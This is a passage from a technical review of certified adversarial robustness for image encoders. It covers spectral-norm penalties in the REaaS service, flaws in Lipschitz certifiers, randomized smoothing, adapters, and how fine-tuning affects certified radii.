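A client could smooth the chain with fewer queries, but the certified radii would be smaller. Training without noise needs only one query per picture and reduced the average certified radius by about a third. Using 1,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000 reduced it by 16 to 18%, and using 100 reduced it by about 42%. Even with 100 copies, smoothing takes 50 times as many queries per test picture as REaaS.

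The timings come from a small encoder with about 550,000 parameters. Qu and colleagues state the server's work per test picture as

O(K_f + T_f² · M_f³),

where K_f is the number of parameters, T_f the number of layers and M_f the number of neurons in the widest layer. By this formula, doubling the depth can make the search four times slower, and doubling the width can make it eight times slower. Smoothing takes O(N · K_f) for N noisy copies, so its cost grows only in proportion to the encoder's size.

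These formulas predict actual times poorly. The widest layer of the REaaS encoder has 16,384 neurons, and with that width the formulas predict that the search would be about 2,000 times slower than smoothing, but it was 70 times faster. One likely reason is that each neuron in a convolution connects to only a few others, while M_f³ allows for full connections. Another is that a convolution uses each of its parameters many times per picture, which K_f leaves out.

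Still, the growth in running time is a serious obstacle for large encoders. ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, has about 800,000 neurons in its first layer alone. Scaling up the measured time of one second with the formula gives more than four months per picture, though the real figure would probably be far lower. The lines' slack also tends to build up over so many layers, so the resulting radius might be close to zero. Dividing by a precomputed norm product takes no noticeable time for an encoder of any size.

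### Norms that come out too small

Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, so it can underestimate the norm. The underestimate is harmless in a training penalty, but it inflates any input-space radius computed from a published product of layer norms. REaaS uses power iteration only in pre-training, so this error does not affect its search for the input-space radius.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trace the largest flaw in the GloRo software to a safeguard against division by zero. In each round of power iteration, the software adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by the result. If a layer's weights are very small, this constant exceeds the length, and the estimated norm falls far below the true one.

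To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. Like any rescaling of features, this left the classifier's real robustness unchanged, but it produced the false certificates at radius 1.58 mentioned earlier. Attacks broke 8,682 of the 10,000 test points, about 87% rather than the larger share given there.

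They found two more flaws in the software. It certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. For extremely small weights, rounding also produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, which caused the software to certify every input at every radius.

Gram iteration removes the underestimate. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, prove that it gives an upper bound at every step. After t − 1 squarings of the matrix, the bound equals

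(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^t,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. This is never less than the largest of them, which dominates the sum as p grows. Even in the worst case, with 256 equal singular values, the bound is too large by a factor of 256^(1/p). That factor is 16 at the start and 1.003 after ten squarings. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

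Their version for convolutions assumes that the image wraps around at its borders, so it can still underestimate the norm of a zero-padded layer. For the earlier kernel (1, −1) on a row of three pixels, the wrap-around norm is 1.73 and the zero-padded norm is 1.80. The wrap-around norm for four pixels, 2, is a valid upper bound for the padded three-pixel layer because setting the extra pixel to zero reproduces the padding.

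### Verified code and rounding

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for checking mathematical proofs about code. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and computes the norms by Gram iteration. Its proof assumes a few standard facts about norms. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the program took 17 minutes to compute the constants and certified 95.74% of the test set at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo software. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, it took 19 hours and certified 46.12%, compared with 46.42% for GloRo. Once the constants are known, each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. The sound computation therefore certified almost as many inputs as GloRo, but the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

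The proof also assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, but real networks round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that this rounding can make the verified program's certificates false. In normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual radii found none.

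An adversary who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and gave the output layer a bias that cancels it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values cause part of the signal to be lost to rounding error. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

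Murray's solution is to bound the rounding error separately and require a wider gap between the class scores. The same idea carries over to REaaS, whose published algorithm makes no allowance for rounding. The company would accept a radius only if

R′_F + E_x + E_ρ < R_F,

where E_x bounds the rounding error in the features of x and E_ρ bounds it for every picture within ρ. The computation of R′_F would also have to round in the safe direction. This can be expensive for bound propagation: GPUPoly, an existing verifier of that kind that accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's networks at 32-bit precision.

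### Trusting the company's answer

Qu and colleagues assume an attacker who alters pictures and a company that answers honestly. The carmaker cannot prove that R is correct without the encoder's weights, but it can look for errors by sending altered pictures to the Feature-API. If one differs from the original by less than R but its features have moved by R_F or more, the company's answer was wrong. If the search finds no such picture, the answer may still be wrong. The company must also use the same encoder for both interfaces, since a radius computed for one version is not valid for the next.

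The company might worry that the second interface helps people copy its encoder. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding certified radii to StolenEncoder, an attack that trains a copy of the encoder on the Feature-API's outputs. Classifiers built on the copies reached 62.3% accuracy without the radii and between 59.4% and 63.4% with them, depending on how much weight the attack gave the radii, even though the extended attack made twice as many queries. This suggests that the radii are of little use to an attacker, but the test covered only one attack and one downstream dataset.

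## Measured gains in certified robustness

To test their penalty, Qu and colleagues pre-trained encoders on either Tiny-ImageNet or the 100,000 unlabelled pictures of STL10. They froze each encoder, the small five-layer network described earlier, and trained a downstream classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on its feature vectors. The tasks were to recognise animals and vehicles (CIFAR10 and STL10), digits from house numbers (SVHN) or the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. They never tested an encoder on the dataset used to pre-train it.

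### Average certified radius by pre-training method

The table below gives the average certified radius (ACR) when the client certifies its classifier with CROWN. The standard encoders come from MoCo or ordinary supervised learning. The adversarial encoders come from adversarial training where labels are available and from Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL) where they are not. RoCL perturbs one copy of each image to raise the contrastive loss, then trains the encoder to give that copy features similar to the other copies'.

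| Pre-training | Task | Standard | Adversarial | Spectral-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, no labels | CIFAR10 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, no labels | SVHN | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.258 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, no labels | STL10 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.090 |
| STL10, no labels | CIFAR10 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.139 |
| STL10, no labels | SVHN | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.272 |
| STL10, no labels | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.027 |
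| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | CIFAR10 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.174 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | SVHN | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.268 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | STL10 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.100 |

The penalty multiplies the ACR by 8 to 45, while adversarial pre-training multiplies it by 1.2 to 2.3. Qu and colleagues report one value per setting, with no error bars, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They used the same penalty strength λ throughout, so tuning λ to one task can't explain the gains on the others.

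Smoothing the downstream classifier instead of running CROWN on it gives a similar picture. For the encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet without labels, the ACR on CIFAR10 is 0.020 with MoCo, 0.024 with RoCL and 0.171 with the penalty. This comparison is less clean, because smoothing needs a noise level and the right level depends on the scale of the features. Qu and colleagues tried five values of σ from 0.125 to 1 and kept the best for each encoder. With 100,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001, smoothing cannot certify an R_F above about 3.8σ, however far the feature vector is from the boundary. If an unpenalised encoder spread its features over distances of 50, this cap would hold its radii down artificially. CROWN has no such cap, and the gap is just as wide there. (A fixed learning rate may still suit some feature scales better than others.)

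### Why adversarial training gains little here

Qu and colleagues say RoCL and adversarial training give weak results because they are designed to resist attacks, not to enlarge certificates. Adversarial training can make a feature stable by letting large contributions cancel, but CROWN does not fully capture this cancellation because it bounds each ReLU separately.

A feature equal to 10 · ReLU(y) − 10 · ReLU(y), computed by two neurons that receive the same input y, is always 0, so no attack can change it. But if y can range from −1 to 1, the upper bound CROWN gives for the feature is 5 at best, because it replaces the first ReLU with its upper line, (y + 1)/2, and the second with a lower line through the origin. With weights of 1 instead of 10, the bound would be 0.5. A spectral-norm penalty shrinks such weights directly, whereas adversarial training doesn't push them down because the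 feature is already stable.

A low ACR under this certificate therefore doesn't mean that RoCL's encoder is easy to attack. Qu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of the penalty's advantage comes from real robustness and how much from a tighter certificate.

### The gain over smoothing the whole system

A client of an ordinary encoder service can already smooth the whole chain g(f(x)) by adding noise to its pictures, if it can afford the queries. That is a much stronger competitor than the unpenalised encoders in the first table. The next table compares it with smoothing in feature space:

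| Pre-training data | Task | No penalty, noise on features | No penalty, noise on pictures | Penalty, noise on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR10 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.171 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | 0.011 | 0.226 | 0.275 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | STL10 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 0.014 | 0.155 | 0.173 |
| STL10 | SVHN | 0.007 | 0.244 | 0.278 |
| STL10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

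Against image noise, the spectral-norm penalty raises the average certified radius (ACR) by 9% on the first task and by 7% to 22% across the first five. The ACR doubles only on Tiny-ImageNet, where all the radii are tiny. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference such as 0.134 versus 0.143 is weak evidence.

Much of the penalty's tenfold gain in the first table probably comes from making the encoder easier for CROWN to bound. The two unpenalised columns both use a standard MoCo encoder, yet on CIFAR10 the ACR is 0.020 when CROWN bounds the encoder and 0.157 when noise is added to the images instead. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in robustness, because a vote over noisy images is a different and usually more stable classifier. But an encoder that supports an ACR of 0.157 is not as fragile as 0.020 implies.

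When a deterministic guarantee is required, the penalised encoder with CROWN does better than adding noise to the images in three of the six settings. These are SVHN with both encoders (0.258 against 0.226, and 0.272 against 0.244) and Tiny-ImageNet. It does worse on CIFAR10 and STL10.

Qu and colleagues smoothed the whole chain with a penalised encoder only after fine-tuning that encoder on noisy images, not with the encoder frozen. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of the penalty on the encoder from the effect of moving the noise into feature space.

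The fine-tuning was part of a test of how much a client could gain from full access to the encoder. With CROWN, the gain is the 11% to 14% reported earlier, for example from 0.138 to 0.157 on CIFAR10. With smoothing, the client can fine-tune the encoder and classifier on noisy images and then smooth the combined model, which raises the ACR from 0.171 to 0.188 on CIFAR10, from 0.275 to 0.302 on SVHN and from 0.143 to 0.151 on STL10. A client without access to the weights therefore gets an ACR 5% to 12% lower than one with full access.

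### How large the radii are

Papers on networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant usually report certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. The penalised encoder's average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR10 is almost the same, at 0.138. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation of length 0.138 could change one of them by 35 of the usual 255 steps, or all of them by about 0.6 of a step each.

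The average certified radius (ACR) limits certified accuracy but doesn't determine it. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so at radius r it is at most ACR / r. At 36/255, or about 0.141, this gives at most 8.5% for the MoCo encoder on CIFAR10 and about 11% for RoCL. For the penalised encoder, whose ACR is near 0.141, the limit at that radius is 98%, which is too loose to be informative, but at a radius of 0.5 it is 28%.

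By the same reasoning, the three CIFAR-10 certified accuracies reported earlier for the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt imply an ACR of at least 0.25. LipNeXt was trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images from the start, whereas the REaaS encoder had to work for tasks that were not part of its training.

Certified radii also depend on image size. Qu and colleagues resized CIFAR10 images before sending them to the service, which scaled them all back to 32 × 32. With the same encoder, the ACR under CROWN was 0.082 for 16 × 16 images, 0.138 for 32 × 32 and 0.303 for 64 × 64. Shrinking a large image averages neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation needs a larger norm to have the same effect. Radii on 224 × 224 ImageNet images are therefore not comparable with radii on CIFAR10 images.

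The ambiguity in the definition of ACR matters more for the small gains than for the large ones. If Qu and colleagues averaged only over correctly classified inputs, as their main text says, then a classifier's mistakes don't lower its ACR. Counting each mistake as a radius of zero would erase the lead of 0.171 over 0.157 if the penalised classifier were right on 8% fewer inputs than its competitor. But they report that its certified accuracy is higher at small radii, so counting the mistakes should widen its lead.

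ACR can be misleading even when defined correctly. A classifier that gave every CIFAR10 picture the same label would be right on 10% of them. Since the company's search stops at a radius of 10, this classifier's ACR would be about 1.0, seven times that of the penalised encoder. Qu and colleagues show certified accuracies, but only as curves.

REaaS also includes a text experiment, with an encoder trained on short film-review sentences and a classifier for longer reviews. The average certificate covered 2.5 words replaced by synonyms. The paper gives no figure for an unpenalised text encoder, so the experiment shows that the interface works on text but not whether the penalty helps.

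### Pre-training with noise

None of the later studies discussed below repeat the REaaS experiments or apply its penalty to a larger shared encoder. Several raise certified robustness without controlling spectral norms.

The simplest alternative is to add noise during pre-training. The unpenalised encoder in REaaS was pre-trained without noise, which puts it at a disadvantage when the client smooths the encoder and classifier together. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*. They pre-trained the image network ResNet-152 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, then froze its features and trained only a last layer on CIFAR10. Noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.25, and "mixed" means a random noise level for each picture, including none.

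| Pre-training pictures | Last layer trained on | Clean accuracy without smoothing | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean pictures | 94.3% | 10.1% |
| Clean | noisy pictures | 23.8% | 16.5% |
| Noisy | clean pictures | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| Noisy | noisy pictures | 77.9% | 72.6% |
| Mixed | clean pictures | 96.0% | 67.3% |

The second row corresponds to the client in REaaS who smooths an ordinary encoder. Adding noise in pre-training raises certified accuracy from 16.5% to 72.6%. The higher figure implies an ACR of at least 0.25 × 0.726, or 0.18, compared with 0.171 for the penalised encoder on the same task. The comparison favours Qiu and colleagues, who used a much larger network and far more pre-training images. It still suggests that a company could help its clients at least as much with noise as with a penalty, if they can afford the queries.

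Encoder size seems to limit all the REaaS results. Qiu and colleagues also trained ResNet-152 on CIFAR10 from scratch, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and certified 49.0%, 38.7%, 29.6% and 20.8% of the test images at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The network's ACR is therefore at least 0.345, nearly twice the 0.188 that Qu and colleagues reached with full access to their small encoder.

Qiu and colleagues present their mixed-noise model, fine-tuned on CIFAR10, as combining 98.0% clean accuracy with 80.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, but these figures belong to different classifiers. The network alone reaches 98.0%, while the smoothed classifier, to which the certificate applies, classifies 90.2% of test images correctly. When they fine-tuned the whole network on clean images only, certified accuracy at the same radius was 71.4%.

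That last result depended on replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation from one image at a time. With batch normalisation, certified accuracy was 12.3%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a change in the batch statistics, which come from clean and noisy images in pre-training but only from clean ones in fine-tuning.

### Certifying adapters

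If the encoder already exists and its owner doesn't want to retrain it, a client can add a small network to correct its response to noise. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, keep the encoder f frozen and train an adapter a, which receives the same noisy picture. A linear layer classifies the sum

f(x + ε) + a(x + ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise. Training the adapter and the linear layer on noisy pictures teaches the adapter to move the noisy features back to where the linear layer can classify them. Ordinary randomized smoothing then provides the certificate.

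On ImageNet, the method performs about as well as others. Using ViT-L, a transformer with about 304 million parameters, Deng and colleagues certify 65.1% of 500 test images at radius 1 and 23.9% at radius 3. A denoising autoencoder based on the same architecture reaches 64.6% and 27.5%. The adapter adds only about 0.3 million parameters.

The CIFAR-10 results are much harder to accept. With the smaller transformer ViT-B/16, Deng and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92.8% at radius 1, while the best competing method in their comparison reaches 37.7%. They also report that the network correctly classifies 96.8% of the images under noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. The smoothed classifier that Qiu and colleagues pre-trained and fine-tuned at this noise level correctly classifies 52.2%.

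One possible explanation is that Deng and colleagues added the noise after enlarging the pictures. ViT-B/16 normally takes 224 × 224 pixels, so each original pixel would become a block of 49, and averaging over the block would cut the noise to a seventh. A radius of 1 on the enlarged picture would then correspond to only about 0.14 on the original. This is a guess, and it would not explain their results with ResNet-110, which normally works at 32 × 32 and for which they report up to 65.1% at radius 1, against 41.2% for the best competitor. Their adapter for this network is the convolutional part of a ResNet-18, which in its standard form has several times as many parameters as ResNet-110, so the improvement may come more from the adapter than from the frozen network. Until somebody reproduces the CIFAR-10 figures, the ImageNet results are the better guide.

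Deng and colleagues state that the method needs access to the encoder's weights. This is clearly true for transformers, where the adapter consists of small corrections to the weight matrices. But for convolutional networks, the formula uses only the encoder's output, so the carmaker could in principle train such an adapter through the Feature-API. It would have to send every noisy picture to the company.

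### Smoothing the encoder itself

The LeFCert variant mentioned earlier, from *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, averages CLIP's feature vectors over noisy copies of the image. The experiments use noise with standard deviation 1, which gives the averaged features a Lipschitz constant of about 0.80. A perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore move them by at most about 0.08, whatever the spectral norms of CLIP's layers.

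The certificate covers a different attack from the one in REaaS. A client has ten labelled example pictures for each of five classes, and the classifier compares a new picture with these examples and with the names of the classes. The attacker alters some of the 50 examples and leaves the new picture alone. On tieredImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the results for up to seven altered examples are:

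| Method | No attack | 3 altered | 7 altered | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert without smoothing | 98% | 92% | 0% | 5 seconds |
| LeFCert with a smoothed encoder | 84% | 42% | 8% | 51 seconds |
| The same, with a denoising model | 96% | 74% | 48% | 61 minutes |

These percentages come from only 50 test pictures, so each one counts for two percentage points. The first method also assumes a stronger attacker, who may replace an example with anything, whereas the smoothed versions assume that each altered example stays within 0.1 of the original. The gap between 48% and 0% is therefore partly due to assuming a weaker attack. The experiments also estimate each average from 1,000 noisy copies, and the published algorithm does not account for the sampling error.

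A client could apply the same constant, L, to changes in the test picture, using R = R_F / L. An R_F of 0.1 would give a radius of 0.125. More noise would lower L further, but it would also make the pictures' average features more alike, which would shrink R_F. The company faces the same trade-off when it strengthens a spectral-norm penalty.

### Spectral regularization in smoothed training

Spectral regularization and noise can also work together. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of both the input and the network's weights. They derive a bound on its error on new data and a radius within which the bound holds. All else equal, smaller spectral norms improve both.

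To lower the norms cheaply, they use the fact that the squared spectral norm of a matrix W is at most

the largest value, over all rows i, of Σ_j ‖w_i‖₂ · ‖w_j‖₂ · |cos(w_i, w_j)|,

where w_i and w_j are rows of W and the sum runs over all rows j. Weight decay already limits the lengths of the rows, so their penalty targets the cosines. They remove the activation functions, which turns the network into a single matrix W = W_n · … · W₁, and feed it Gaussian noise. The correlation between two outputs then equals the cosine between the corresponding rows. The penalty is the sum of the absolute correlations, multiplied by a coefficient α of 0.1 or 0.2. Because they compute it only once per epoch, training takes just 0.5% to 3.3% longer.

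A low penalty doesn't guarantee a low norm product. The earlier pair of layers, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), has a norm product of 4 but the smallest possible penalty, because the rows of the combined matrix are at right angles. The penalty also ignores the lengths of the rows. In tests on small fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, the norm product fell as α grew, though large values of α reduced training accuracy.

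Jin and colleagues compared certified accuracy with and without the penalty on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report a consistent but "modest" increase in the certified radius, shown only as curves. They warn against comparing their figures with those of standard smoothing, because their classifier also averages over noisy weights. Their radius formula is also more conservative. For the earlier example with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, it gives a radius of 0.61, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.73.

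The gain is much smaller than the factors of 8 to 45 in REaaS, which fits the view that much of the REaaS gain came from tightening CROWN's bounds. Randomized smoothing doesn't bound the network layer by layer, so smaller norms can improve its certificate only by making the votes more stable. But the certificate is not the only difference between the two experiments, since Jin and colleagues trained each network with labels for a single task and did not reuse any of them as a frozen encoder.

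## Retraining the readout and fine-tuning the encoder

The carmaker in the earlier sections trains only its own classifier, not the company's encoder. Clients who have the encoder's weights often fine-tune it, or continue training it on their own pictures. This usually improves accuracy on the new task, but it also changes the network for which the company calculated L.

### What stays fixed with a frozen encoder

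If the encoder is frozen, L still holds, and a new classifier changes only R_F. The carmaker's second encoder, for example, had a norm product of 1.8. If retraining the readout on it raises R_F from 0.3 to 0.36, the certified radius rises from 0.167 to 0.2.

If the encoder has batch-normalisation layers, the client has to freeze their stored statistics as well as the weight matrices to keep the bound from changing. Each of these layers contributes a factor of |g|/s to the bound, and training software normally updates the stored standard deviation s whenever the network runs in training mode. If s drifts from 2 to 1.6 on the client's pictures, the factor rises by 25% even though no weight has changed.

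Changing the activation functions can also raise the bound on L. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) studies fine-tuning that adjusts the activations and can leave the weights unchanged. The norm product then stays the same, but if the Lipschitz constants of five activations each rise from 1 to 1.1, the bound grows by a factor of 1.61.

### How far fine-tuning can raise the norm product

Fine-tuning replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + Δ, where Δ is the total update. The new matrix can stretch a vector by no more than the two stretches added together, so

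‖W + Δ‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖₂ + ‖Δ‖₂.

If an encoder has five layers of norm 1 and fine-tuning adds an update of norm 0.2 to each, each layer's norm can reach 1.2, and the product of the norms can reach 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. With an R_F of 0.6, the certified radius would fall from 0.6 to 0.24. A client who kept dividing by the old bound of 1 could overstate the radius by a factor of 2.49, or 6.2 with ten layers.

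The norm rises by the full 0.2 only if the update acts on the direction the layer already stretches most and pushes it the same way. For W = diag(1, 0.5), the update diag(0.2, 0) raises the norm to 1.2, while diag(0, 0.2) leaves it at 1 and diag(−0.2, 0) lowers it to 0.8. Fewer updates are harmless for orthogonal layers, because lengthening any direction raises the norm.

After fine-tuning, the client therefore has to measure the norm of every changed layer again, with a method such as Gram iteration that cannot underestimate it. Frozen layers keep their old norms. If only the last two of the five layers changed, the product would be at most 1.44.

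R_F also needs recomputing, because limiting the norms does not limit how far fine-tuning moves a given picture's feature vector. A uniformly mid-grey 32 × 32 colour picture has a Euclidean length of about 27.7, so a first-layer update of norm 0.2 could shift that layer's output by 5.5. In REaaS, the company would also have to repeat its search for every picture.

### Limiting the updates

A client could instead decide in advance how much the bound may grow. If all five layers have norm 1, limiting each layer's total update to a norm of 0.019 keeps the product of the norms from rising by more than 10%. The training program scales back any total update that exceeds this limit. The client can then certify with 1.1 · L, whatever pictures it used for fine-tuning.

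Some optimisers, such as Muon, already limit the size of each step. Muon brings the singular values of each update close to 1, then multiplies the update by the learning rate η. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) explains that the spectral norm of each update is then at most η, provided that the polynomial Muon uses to adjust the singular values never takes them above 1. With η = 0.0001, 2,000 steps can change a layer's weight matrix by at most 0.2 in spectral norm.

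Weight decay of strength λ turns the limit on each step into a limit on the layer. Each step replaces W with (1 − ηλ)W + ηU, where U has a norm of at most 1. If W has a norm of at most 1/λ, the new norm is at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

With λ = 1, layers that start with a norm of at most 1 stay at or below 1 however long the client trains. But the decay also gradually shrinks the pre-trained weights toward zero, leaving them at 82% of their original size after 2,000 steps at this learning rate.

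### What the Tangent Attack measures

Yang and colleagues tested retrained readouts and fine-tuned encoders, but they measured robustness with the Tangent Attack rather than a certificate. This attack needs only the predicted labels. It adds random noise to a picture until some noisy copies get a different label, picks the one nearest the original, and searches along the line between them for the point where the label changes. It then tries small changes around that point to estimate which way the decision boundary faces, uses the estimate to choose a better direction from the original picture, and searches along the new line. Yang and colleagues ran 40 such rounds per picture.

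The attack always ends with an image that the classifier labels differently from the original. The distance between the two images is therefore an upper bound on the original's distance to the decision boundary, while a certified radius is a lower bound. If the attack ends at a distance of 0.8, no valid certificate can exceed 0.8, but an adversarial example may still exist at 0.3. When regularization increases the average distance at which the attack ends, the boundary has probably moved away, but the attack may also have become less effective at finding it.

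### Results with the rep-spectral penalty

The table compares encoders trained with and without the rep-spectral penalty, which leaves out the readout. "Distance" is the average distance that the Tangent Attack found. Yang and colleagues give most of the values only in charts.

| Training | Readout | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points in the plane (XOR) | trained with the network | all four points right either way | larger |
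| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | trained with the network | slightly lower | larger |
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | retrained on frozen features | no loss | larger |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | trained with the network | higher | larger |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | trained on frozen features | slightly higher | slightly larger |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | new, with the encoder fine-tuned | 0.2% lower, at about 96% | substantially larger |
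| ResNet50 on ImageNet, then dogs, flowers or indoor scenes | new, with the encoder fine-tuned | at most 2% lower | about 10% larger |

The dog, flower and indoor tests used five runs each, and the others used ten. On the XOR task, where opposite corners of a square share a label, the penalty visibly widened the margin around the four points, while the all-layer penalty of Yoshida and Miyato barely moved the boundary.

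The MNIST test with a retrained readout comes closest to the carmaker's situation. Yang and colleagues discarded the original readout, froze the hidden layer and trained a new readout by logistic regression. The all-layer penalty again gave smaller distances than theirs. They describe the new readout as unregularized, yet their appendix lists their software's default penalty on its weights. This penalty affects small features more, because they need larger readout weights to reach the same scores. Part of the gain could therefore come from the readout rather than the encoder. The new readout also had to recognise the same digits as the old one, so this was not a new task.

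For ResNet18 trained with labels, the two penalties performed almost equally well. The gain came mostly from images that were close to the decision boundary, which matter most to an attacker. Barlow Twins, the self-supervised method, showed the same pattern, but its average gain was small. Yang and colleagues call this small gain the more important limitation of their results, because self-supervised encoders were their main motivation.

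### More regularization while fine-tuning

For the transfer tests, Yang and colleagues pre-trained ResNet50 for 120 epochs and applied the penalty during the last third. On CIFAR-10 they then fine-tuned the encoder at a fifth of the readout's learning rate, so the hidden layers changed only a little. The penalised encoder kept its advantage after fine-tuning, at least under attack. They do not report the norms after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the original bound remained.

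Distances were greatest with a penalty in pre-training and none in fine-tuning. Adding one during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness, whether it was the rep-spectral penalty, the all-layer penalty or batch spectral shrinkage, which suppresses the weakest directions in a batch of features and was designed to improve accuracy. All the combinations reached about 96% accuracy, so a client could not have detected the difference in robustness from accuracy alone.

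The cause is unclear, but batch normalisation is one possible explanation. ResNet50 normally has a batch normalisation layer after every convolution, which cancels the effect of smaller weights on the output. But halving the weights doubles the gradient, so the same learning rate changes them four times as much relative to their size. By shrinking the weights, a penalty could therefore move the encoder further from its robust starting point during fine-tuning.

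The all-layer penalty also acts on the new readout. If it keeps the readout's weights small, the classification loss can still raise the scores by making the features larger and the encoder steeper. Alternatively, the penalty may pull the new classes closer together before the encoder has learned to separate them. Measuring the layer norms and R_F before and after fine-tuning could help distinguish these explanations.

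### How robustness passes to a readout

The next results concern encoders made robust by adversarial training rather than by small spectral norms. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) defines an encoder's adversarial sensitivity as the maximum distance an attack with a fixed budget can move its feature vector, averaged over a set of images. The measure needs no labels, so a client can compute it before training a classifier.

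Their first theorem bounds the increase in a readout's average loss under attack. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the increase is at most twice the sensitivity times the length of the readout's longest weight vector. With an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and a readout for CIFAR-10, the sensitivity was 0.98 and the longest weight vector 4.4, which gives a bound of 8.6, compared with a measured increase of 0.74.

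The second theorem states that a picture keeps its label if the attack cannot move its features further than the readout's R_F. The argument is the same as for R = R_F / L, but it uses the actual shift for one picture instead of L times the perturbation. Only 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures met this condition, and all of them kept their labels, while 42.2% of the pictures withstood the attack. But Nern and colleagues estimate the shift with an attack, which can miss the worst case, so even the pictures that met the condition have no certificate.

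Training the readouts with a penalty on the weights cut the longest weight vector on CIFAR-10 from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. The sensitivity stayed at 0.98 because the encoder was frozen. The smaller increase in loss is weak evidence of robustness, since halving the weights of a bias-free readout also reduces that increase without changing any predicted label.

The following table gives accuracy on clean images and under attack for readouts on frozen encoders and for fully fine-tuned networks. The last column is for networks whose readout was trained before fine-tuning started.

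| Pre-training | New task | Frozen: clean / attacked | Fine-tuned: clean / attacked | Readout first: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
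| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on CIFAR-10 and raised its sensitivity from 0.98 to 8.93. It had the opposite effect on the ImageNet encoder. Before fine-tuning, that encoder's sensitivity was only 1.27 on ImageNet, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Nern and colleagues had enlarged these pictures to 256 × 256, which made them look very different from photographs, and they suggest that this shift probably caused the high sensitivity. Fine-tuning let the encoder adapt, and its sensitivity on Fashion-MNIST fell to 9.0.

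A frozen encoder can therefore be stable on the company's pictures but unstable on a client's. A bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms avoids this problem because it holds for every possible input, including enlarged pictures of shoes.

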